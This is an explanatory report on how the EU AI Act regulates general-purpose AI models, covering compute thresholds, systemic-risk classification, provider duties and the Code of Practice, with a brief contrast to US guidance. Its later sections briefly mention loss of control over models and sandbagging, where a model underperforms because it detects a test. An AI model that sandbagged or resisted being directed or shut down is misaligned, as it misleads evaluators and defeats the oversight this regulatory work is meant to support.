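# Regulating general-purpose AI: EU duties for models with systemic risk and US guidance and tools

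## Why reusable AI models are hard to regulate

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. One such model can summarise a contract, write software and mark an essay, although its developer did not train it specifically for any of these jobs. This makes it hard to regulate, because most product rules are based on the product's intended use. The European Union (EU) responded with its AI Act of 2024, which puts binding duties on the companies that develop these models. The United States federal government has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and testing tools, though in 2026 it also began reviewing the strongest models before release.

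### Models and systems

Most AI that regulators dealt with before ChatGPT did a single job. To predict loan defaults, for example, a bank would train a model on some of its past loan records and test it on the rest. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why such task-specific AI was comparatively easy to oversee. The tester knew what the model was for and what inputs it would receive, had the correct answers, and could expect another tester with the same data to get the same result. The developer often worked closely with the customer, so both could foresee most of the harm the model might do.

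Developers train a general-purpose language model by hiding words in a very large body of text and having the model fill the gaps. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of the text, which turns out to be useful for many tasks the model wasn't trained for. Another company can then adapt the model through fine-tuning, which is extra training on the company's own examples. This can happen without the company knowing how the developer built the model or the developer knowing what the company wants it for.

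The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the working product. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of a system but not a system on its own, because it needs further parts such as a user interface (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) combines this distinction with the one between specific and general purposes. A tool that sorts CVs has a specific purpose and ChatGPT has a general one, but both are systems that could run on the same general-purpose model. The Act has no chapter for single-purpose models like the bank's default predictor. It regulates them only indirectly, through the rules for the systems that contain them.

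### One model in a hospital, a bank and a school

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and offers it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which other companies' software sends text to the model and receives its answers. The developer knows what data the model was trained on and how it did in tests. It can retrain the model, add filters or cut off a customer. But it does not know most of the products that will be built on the model.

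A software company uses the API to build an assistant that reads documents and drafts replies. It writes the instructions that the model receives with each request, connects the assistant to customers' files and designs the user interface. The company therefore knows what the product should do and controls much of its behavior. But it knows only what the developer chooses or has to disclose about the training data, and it cannot fix a fault inside the model.

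The company sells the assistant to a hospital whose doctors use it to summarise patients' notes, a bank that uses it to score loan applicants, and a school that uses it to mark exams. The hospital, bank and school have the least control over the technology, but they know who the patients, applicants and pupils are, and they decide whether a member of staff checks the output before anyone acts on it. The errors that matter also differ between them. A test that would catch an allergy missing from a summary could easily miss an unfair refusal of credit.

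A model's legal position also depends on where it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, among its examples of high-risk uses. Its medical example is AI in robot-assisted surgery, which is quite different from summarising notes. The same model may therefore be part of a high-risk system at the bank and the school but not at the hospital.

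The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines each party's role. A provider develops a model or a system and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. So the developer is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the hospital, bank and school are deployers. The software company is also a downstream company, meaning one that builds on or modifies another company's model.

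These roles can shift. If the software company had sold its assistant for ordinary office work and the bank had then used it for credit scoring, the bank would have become the provider of a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule in Article 25 of the Act that would then require the software company to cooperate with the bank.

Long supply chains are not new, and courts can usually apply existing law to them. Wang and colleagues give the American "component parts doctrine" as an example. A company that supplies a part for someone else's product is liable for harm only if the part itself was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in the fitting. The doctrine depends on courts being able to tell the part from the finished product. Fine-tuning a model changes the part itself, so a court would have to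 establish who changed what and which change led to the harm, which makes cases long and expensive.

Foreseeability is another obstacle. Courts seldom hold a maker liable for harm it could not have foreseen, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues still see reasons to hold model developers responsible. There are few of them, the companies downstream depend on them heavily, and they keep control of the systems they release. Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

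### A law that sorted AI by purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal followed European product safety law, in which a manufacturer declares what a product is for and that purpose determines the rules. It would ban a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses, require some transparency for certain others and leave the rest alone. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations.

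A system's level of risk depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Many of the detailed requirements also depended on that purpose. A provider had to test a high-risk system against measures that suited its purpose and train it on data that represented the people on whom customers would use it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against and no particular group of people for the training data to represent.

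Legislators could deal with this gap in two ways, but both have drawbacks. If they treated a model without a purpose as having no risk level, its developer would have no duties, however widely the model spread. If they treated it as having every purpose a customer might find for it, the developer would have to meet requirements for uses it didn't know about.

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, first proposed exempting general-purpose AI systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which added an article on these systems. Under this text, they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

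France, which held the presidency next, reversed this and extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency kept that idea but left the details to later legislation. It also let providers avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how its popularity surprised EU legislators. The European Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, so it had time to react. In June 2023 it voted to put duties on the developers of what it called foundation models, however customers used them. Developers would have to identify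 foreseeable harm from their models to people's health and rights, the environment and democratic institutions, and reduce it with the help of independent experts.

Several governments thought the Parliament's approach went too far. Germany, France and Italy came out against it on 10 November 2023, and the Council favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reports that members of the Parliament walked out of a meeting after member states asked to exempt foundation models altogether. The final round of talks began on 6 December, and negotiators spent more than 22 hours on the rules for general-purpose AI alone.

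The negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models, in two tiers. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final text, sets them out. All providers would have to document their models and pass information to the companies that build on them. Providers of models with systemic risk, a class defined mainly by training compute above 10^25 FLOP, would also have to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

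Some critics saw this as abandoning the idea of regulating by risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* disagrees, arguing that some risks are not tied to any one use. It also points to a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which sets basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms. That seems a fair reading, though the new chapter did make regulators look at what a model can do, rather than at what a product is for, as they do under the high-risk rules.

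The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In 2026 an EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the dates for high-risk systems, among other changes. The definitions of model, system, provider, deployer and intended purpose stayed the same, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

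### Training compute and FLOP

The negotiators could not classify these models by purpose, so they chose to identify the most capable ones mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or 1 followed by 25 zeros.

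*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives a rough method of estimation, which is to multiply the speed of the computers by the number of seconds for which they ran. Take 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and run them for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

FLOP here means the total number of operations, so half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total. "FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two. *EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the EU's thresholds in operations per second.

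Wang and colleagues consider technical properties such as compute and size poor proxies for many of the harms that worry people, but they understand why regulators use them. These properties are easy to define and measure, and when a model's uses have little in common, there is little else to regulate at the level of the model.

### Law, guidance, standards and tests

The instruments governments use to deal with AI differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. Binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce, for instance with fines, while voluntary guidance recommends a way of working and carries no penalty. The main American example of such guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes guidance and measurement methods but does not regulate.

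The EU also issues guidance. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not legally binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, points out. Recitals are not binding on their own either, although courts use them to interpret the articles.

Technical standards are specifications that experts agree on in a standards body, and following them is normally voluntary. Under EU law, a company that follows a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary.

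Testing tools, by contrast, measure models without setting requirements, so someone else has to decide what score is good enough. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), for example, runs a language model through a range of scenarios and scores it on seven measures, including accuracy, robustness, bias and toxicity.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal force. A hospital can write guidance into its contract with a software supplier, and a supplier that ignores it is in breach of contract. A government can do the same for everything it buys, which may leave companies that want its business little choice but to follow the guidance. In a negligence lawsuit, a court may consider published guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

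The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet the duties on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission may reduce a company's fine in light of commitments it made under the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to examine them more closely.

### The two approaches

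Regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha observes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU imposes duties on developers because of what their models can do, before anyone knows how a particular customer will use them. The US federal government has mostly offered methods for finding and reducing risks and let companies decide whether to apply them. Its 2026 reviews of the strongest models are a partial exception. The two approaches differ on whether the law should require developers of reusable models to look for and reduce risks, or whether guidance, testing and existing law on particular uses are enough.

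## How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a model must determine whether the model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it poses systemic risk. Articles 3, 51 and 52 and Annex XIII contain the legal tests, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies them. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

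### Which models are general-purpose

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", handle many tasks and fit into many products. The article excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The definition sets no measurable threshold, and the Commission decided it could not list every task such a model should manage, so it chose an indicative criterion instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

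The 10^23 FLOP figure is based on one of the Act's recitals, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general enough to count as general-purpose. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its draft had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

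Language matters because a model that can generate it can also use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but the Commission includes them because it considers their output varied enough.

The criterion can misclassify a model in either direction, in which case the model's actual abilities determine whether it is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech or only generates songs from a prompt is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is good at many different tasks. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the draft treated the figure as a rebuttable presumption, while the final guidelines do not.

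### What the law means by systemic risk

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, the companies that build on the model and sell the results. The European Commission gives loss of control over a model as one example.

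"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission treats this as a relative standard and expects the bar to rise as models improve. A model could therefore be among the most advanced at release and, without changing, fall well short of them two years later.

### Systemic risk and high-risk systems

The Act classifies high-risk systems differently from models with systemic risk. The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act gives no general definition of "high risk" and identifies these systems by their function. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself one of those products, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is used in a listed area such as hiring or credit scoring.

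Systemic risk, by contrast, is a property of the model and doesn't depend on the developer's customers using it for anything sensitive. If a bank scores loan applicants with a system built on a small model, the system is high-risk but the model does not pose systemic risk. If the bank writes its newsletter with one of the most advanced models, the model is classed as posing systemic risk but the newsletter tool is not a high-risk system. If it scores loans with the advanced model, both sets of rules apply, one to the system and the other to the model.

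An AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, may be a high-risk system because of its use. The European Commission may also count the underlying model's autonomy and use of tools as reasons to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also uses the phrase "systemic risk" but doesn't define it. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under that law (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The decision applied to ChatGPT as an online service, not to an OpenAI model under the AI Act.

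### Two routes into the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this part of the Act, since the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no amendments to Article 51 or 52.

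The 10^25 FLOP threshold is part of the first route. The law presumes that a model trained with more than this total has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission does not have to prove it, and a provider that disagrees has to argue otherwise.

Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. In practice, its provider would have little guidance for judging this, because the guidelines leave the choice of benchmarks to future delegated acts, which are rules the Commission can adopt under powers the Act gives it. Until the Commission adopts such rules, a provider must notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or if the provider makes a large enough change to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also use delegated acts to change the threshold.

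### Working out the compute

The European Commission accepts two methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware, as in the earlier example with 10,000 chips, but takes the chips' peak speed and multiplies it by the share they actually achieved, known as utilisation. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation:

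200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The other method starts from the model itself. For many large language models, a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each training token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

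Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes high-impact capabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data comes out below the line:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model could also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

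Providers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they should document their assumptions. That margin doesn't change the outcome for either model here. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would be harder to rely on, because the true figure could be above 10^25.

The formula covers only the main calculation. For the systemic-risk threshold, the law counts cumulative compute, which includes everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning. The guidelines are specific about several items:

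- If a developer trains on synthetic data (text that another model generated) and keeps that data private, the compute spent generating it counts. This includes rejected output. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count.
- If a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges several models, the compute that went into the earlier training counts.
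- Testing does not count, and neither do failed experiments or research that only taught the staff something.
- In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model does not count. Nor does the compute for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had the 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens, and kept that text private. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, although the model is no larger and was trained on no more data. If the developer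 published the synthetic text, the extra compute would no longer count, because the Commission reasons that published synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that its model will meet it. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the requirement because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission at that point, possibly months before there is a finished model to test.

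A developer whose compute estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the compute it uses, including any used to improve the model after release. The Commission treats all the developer's later work on a model as part of its lifecycle, so the developer can't restart the count by calling an update a new model.

The notification should state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider. The Commission has had the power to take decisions under Article 52 since August 2025, and the rules on models became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it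 up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Rebutting the presumption

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must supply the evidence. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools.

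A provider's most promising argument is probably that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The argument would be more likely to succeed for a specialised model just above the threshold than for a general chatbot at five times the threshold. It should become easier to make for models only slightly above 10^25 as leading developers use more compute.

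Safety measures are not a valid argument that a model poses no systemic risk. If a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, the Commission would treat those refusals as a way of managing the risk, which the rules for this class of models require anyway. This seems right, since otherwise a company could leave the class because of its safeguards and then have no duty under these rules to maintain them.

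The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response before deciding. If it accepts them, the model stops being classified as posing systemic risk on the day the provider learns of the decision. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse the decision.

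### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider. Several criteria concern how the developer made the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its data, and its training compute, which can also be indicated by the cost, time or energy used in training. Others concern what the model can do. These include the kinds of input and output it handles (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, and the tools it can use.

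The remaining criteria concern reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users also matters, but the annex sets no threshold for them. If 12,000 European companies signed up to use the 70-billion-parameter model, it would meet the threshold for business users but would not automatically be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria before deciding, and Annex XIII assigns no weights to the criteria. The Commission's research service has published an outside study on reach, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025).

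The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies often fine-tune models that others have developed. The Act says that a modification can create a new model, but not how large the modification has to be. If every change counted, a small company that trained a model on a few thousand customer emails could have the duties of a model developer.

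The European Commission considers the company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training did. Suppose a company fine-tunes all the parameters of the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

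A third of the original model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has used 1/5,000 of that, so it has not become a provider. To become one, it would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a company modifying a model can't estimate that compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 1,400 times the compute used in the billion-token fine-tuning.

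The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It also doesn't rely on the calculation alone, since the underlying test is whether the change is significant. That leaves some room to deal with a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous, although companies have no numerical threshold for judging when such a modification counts as significant.

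A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its changes and the new data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this limit as support for innovation. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

A modification can also put a model in the systemic-risk class. If another company trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a further 10 trillion tokens, it would use 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of the original compute, and would become the provider of the modified model. Because the compute used to train the original model also counts, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold.

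### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of their training data, because releasing a model reveals little about either.

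The European Commission counts an open-weight model as open source only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence can't ban commercial use or require companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. It can include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. The provider also has to publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, and it can't charge for access. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts as charging, but selling optional support does not.

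The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the parameters and related information already provides a high level of transparency. This is a reasonable argument for dropping some paperwork but a poor one for dropping the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because publishing a model's parameters does neither. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't take them back, so it has good reason to assess the risks before release. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model would be exempt if it released the model under a suitable licence, unless the Commission designated the model. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would not be exempt under any licence.

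### Is "systemic risk" just a word for uncertainty?

Carey accepts that these models need regulation but thinks that systemic risk is a poor legal category for regulating them. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread because banks and markets depend on one another, as in the 2008 crisis. In the AI Act, it also covers harm to democracy, equality and public services, much of which is still speculative. According to Carey, lawmakers used the term as a proxy for their uncertainty about what the models might do.

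The tests for entering the class don't resolve that uncertainty, because neither identifies what harm to look for. High-impact capabilities are those of the best current models, and the compute threshold comes from the performance of earlier models. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was the right policy, but by then the earlier view was already in law.

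Carey also worries about who decides the details. Many are left to the Code of Practice, which the developers of the most capable models helped draft, and they may prefer risks that engineers can measure. The third draft, the latest available to Carey, moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers had to consider to an optional one. Companies that build products on a systemic-risk model also have few duties for those products unless the products are high-risk, even though people encounter the model's risks through them. Carey concedes that giving these companies more duties could overburden the smaller ones.

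The best reply is that the class determines who has to look for risks, and lawmakers can define it without knowing what the risks are. In the same way, they can require inspections of every dam above a certain height without knowing which dams have cracks. On this view, uncertainty about the harms is a reason to have the class, because lawmakers could regulate well-understood harms directly.

Carey's claim that the threshold gives no certainty in advance also seems too strong, because developers plan their compute before training and can usually tell whether the presumption will apply. Carey rightly objects that a model below the threshold could still be dangerous, for instance as part of critical infrastructure. However, the Commission can designate such a model, and the high-risk rules cover many of the systems that would use it.

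The criticism is much stronger where no numerical threshold applies. To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model does not match "the most advanced models". The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway in deciding what this means. Designation depends on seven criteria with no fixed weights. A developer can therefore predict fairly well whether it will have to notify the Commission, but not whether the Commission would accept its rebuttal or designate a smaller model.

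## What the EU requires of these models and how it enforces it

Most of a model provider's duties are in two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

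### Duties for all general-purpose models

The first of the four duties on the European Commission's *Article 53* page is to keep technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider hands this over only when a national authority or the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) asks for it. Nobody has to approve the documents before release.

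The second duty is to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a software company that sells a bank an assistant for credit scoring needs to know the model's weaknesses before it can properly test that high-risk system. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

Providers also need a policy for complying with copyright law. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the owner has reserved that right. A provider must find and respect these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

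Finally, providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. But many developers have published only sketchy information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an August 2026 interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

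### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties. According to RGPD's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. Finally, they must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

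The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how far a provider has to reduce a risk. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail eventually. Until they exist, providers can rely on the Code of Practice.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters, which independent experts drafted. The Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The third and longest chapter, Safety and Security, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter's text is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

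### The safety framework

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier signs the Code. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027, before the main training run, and plans to release the model on 6 September.

The developer first needs a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework sets out when the developer will run quick tests during training, which risk levels it distinguishes, what safeguards each level would require, and who is responsible for what. For the main risks, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

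A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The developer's deadline is therefore 1 March. After approving the framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. After release, it must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the framework is inadequate.

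During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as each time the training compute doubles. If the results are worrying, it must investigate further. Whatever the results, it must complete a full risk assessment before release.

### The four named risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model making it much easier for someone to design or obtain a weapon.
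- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated attacks, for instance with a model that finds and exploits software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code suggests many possible risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and concentration of power, but each signatory decides which of them its model poses.

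This partly answers Carey's complaint that the third draft made risks to fundamental rights optional. Under the final text, a company must include them in its search for systemic risks, though it may conclude that none of them is systemic. The European Commission seems to expect more, since its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks as something providers must address.

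For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could happen, gathers evidence from outside its own tests, evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The evaluations have to show what the model could do for a capable and determined user. If criminals would fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers should too. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it has detected a test.

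### When a risk is acceptable

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum level of risk. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. For each of the four named risks, they define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company considers the next level of danger before the model reaches it.

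The imagined developer might define three tiers for cyber offence. At the first, the model helps beginners carry out simple attacks. At the second, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software with little help. At the third, it can take over a large company's network on its own. The framework might allow release at the second tier only if the developer blocks dangerous requests and limits its strongest hacking tools to vetted customers.

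The company has to add a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after release, and users may get around the safeguards. If a model came close to the second tier in testing, a cautious company would treat it as having reached that tier.

Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. For example, if outside testers bypassed a developer's cyber filters in two days, the developer would have to improve the filters and test them again, even if that delayed the launch.

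This is the most demanding promise in the chapter, but it depends heavily on the company's judgement. A company could choose lenient tiers or a small margin and still follow the procedure. The AI Office would then have to argue that the criteria weren't "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. But the company has to explain its reasoning in writing beforehand, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria just before a launch.

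### Outside evaluation

In addition to the developer's own testers, qualified evaluators who are financially and otherwise independent of it have to test the model. They need enough computing power, information and time, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the imagined developer might give its evaluators the four weeks from 5 to 30 July.

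One of the two exceptions applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The newer model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model probably couldn't.

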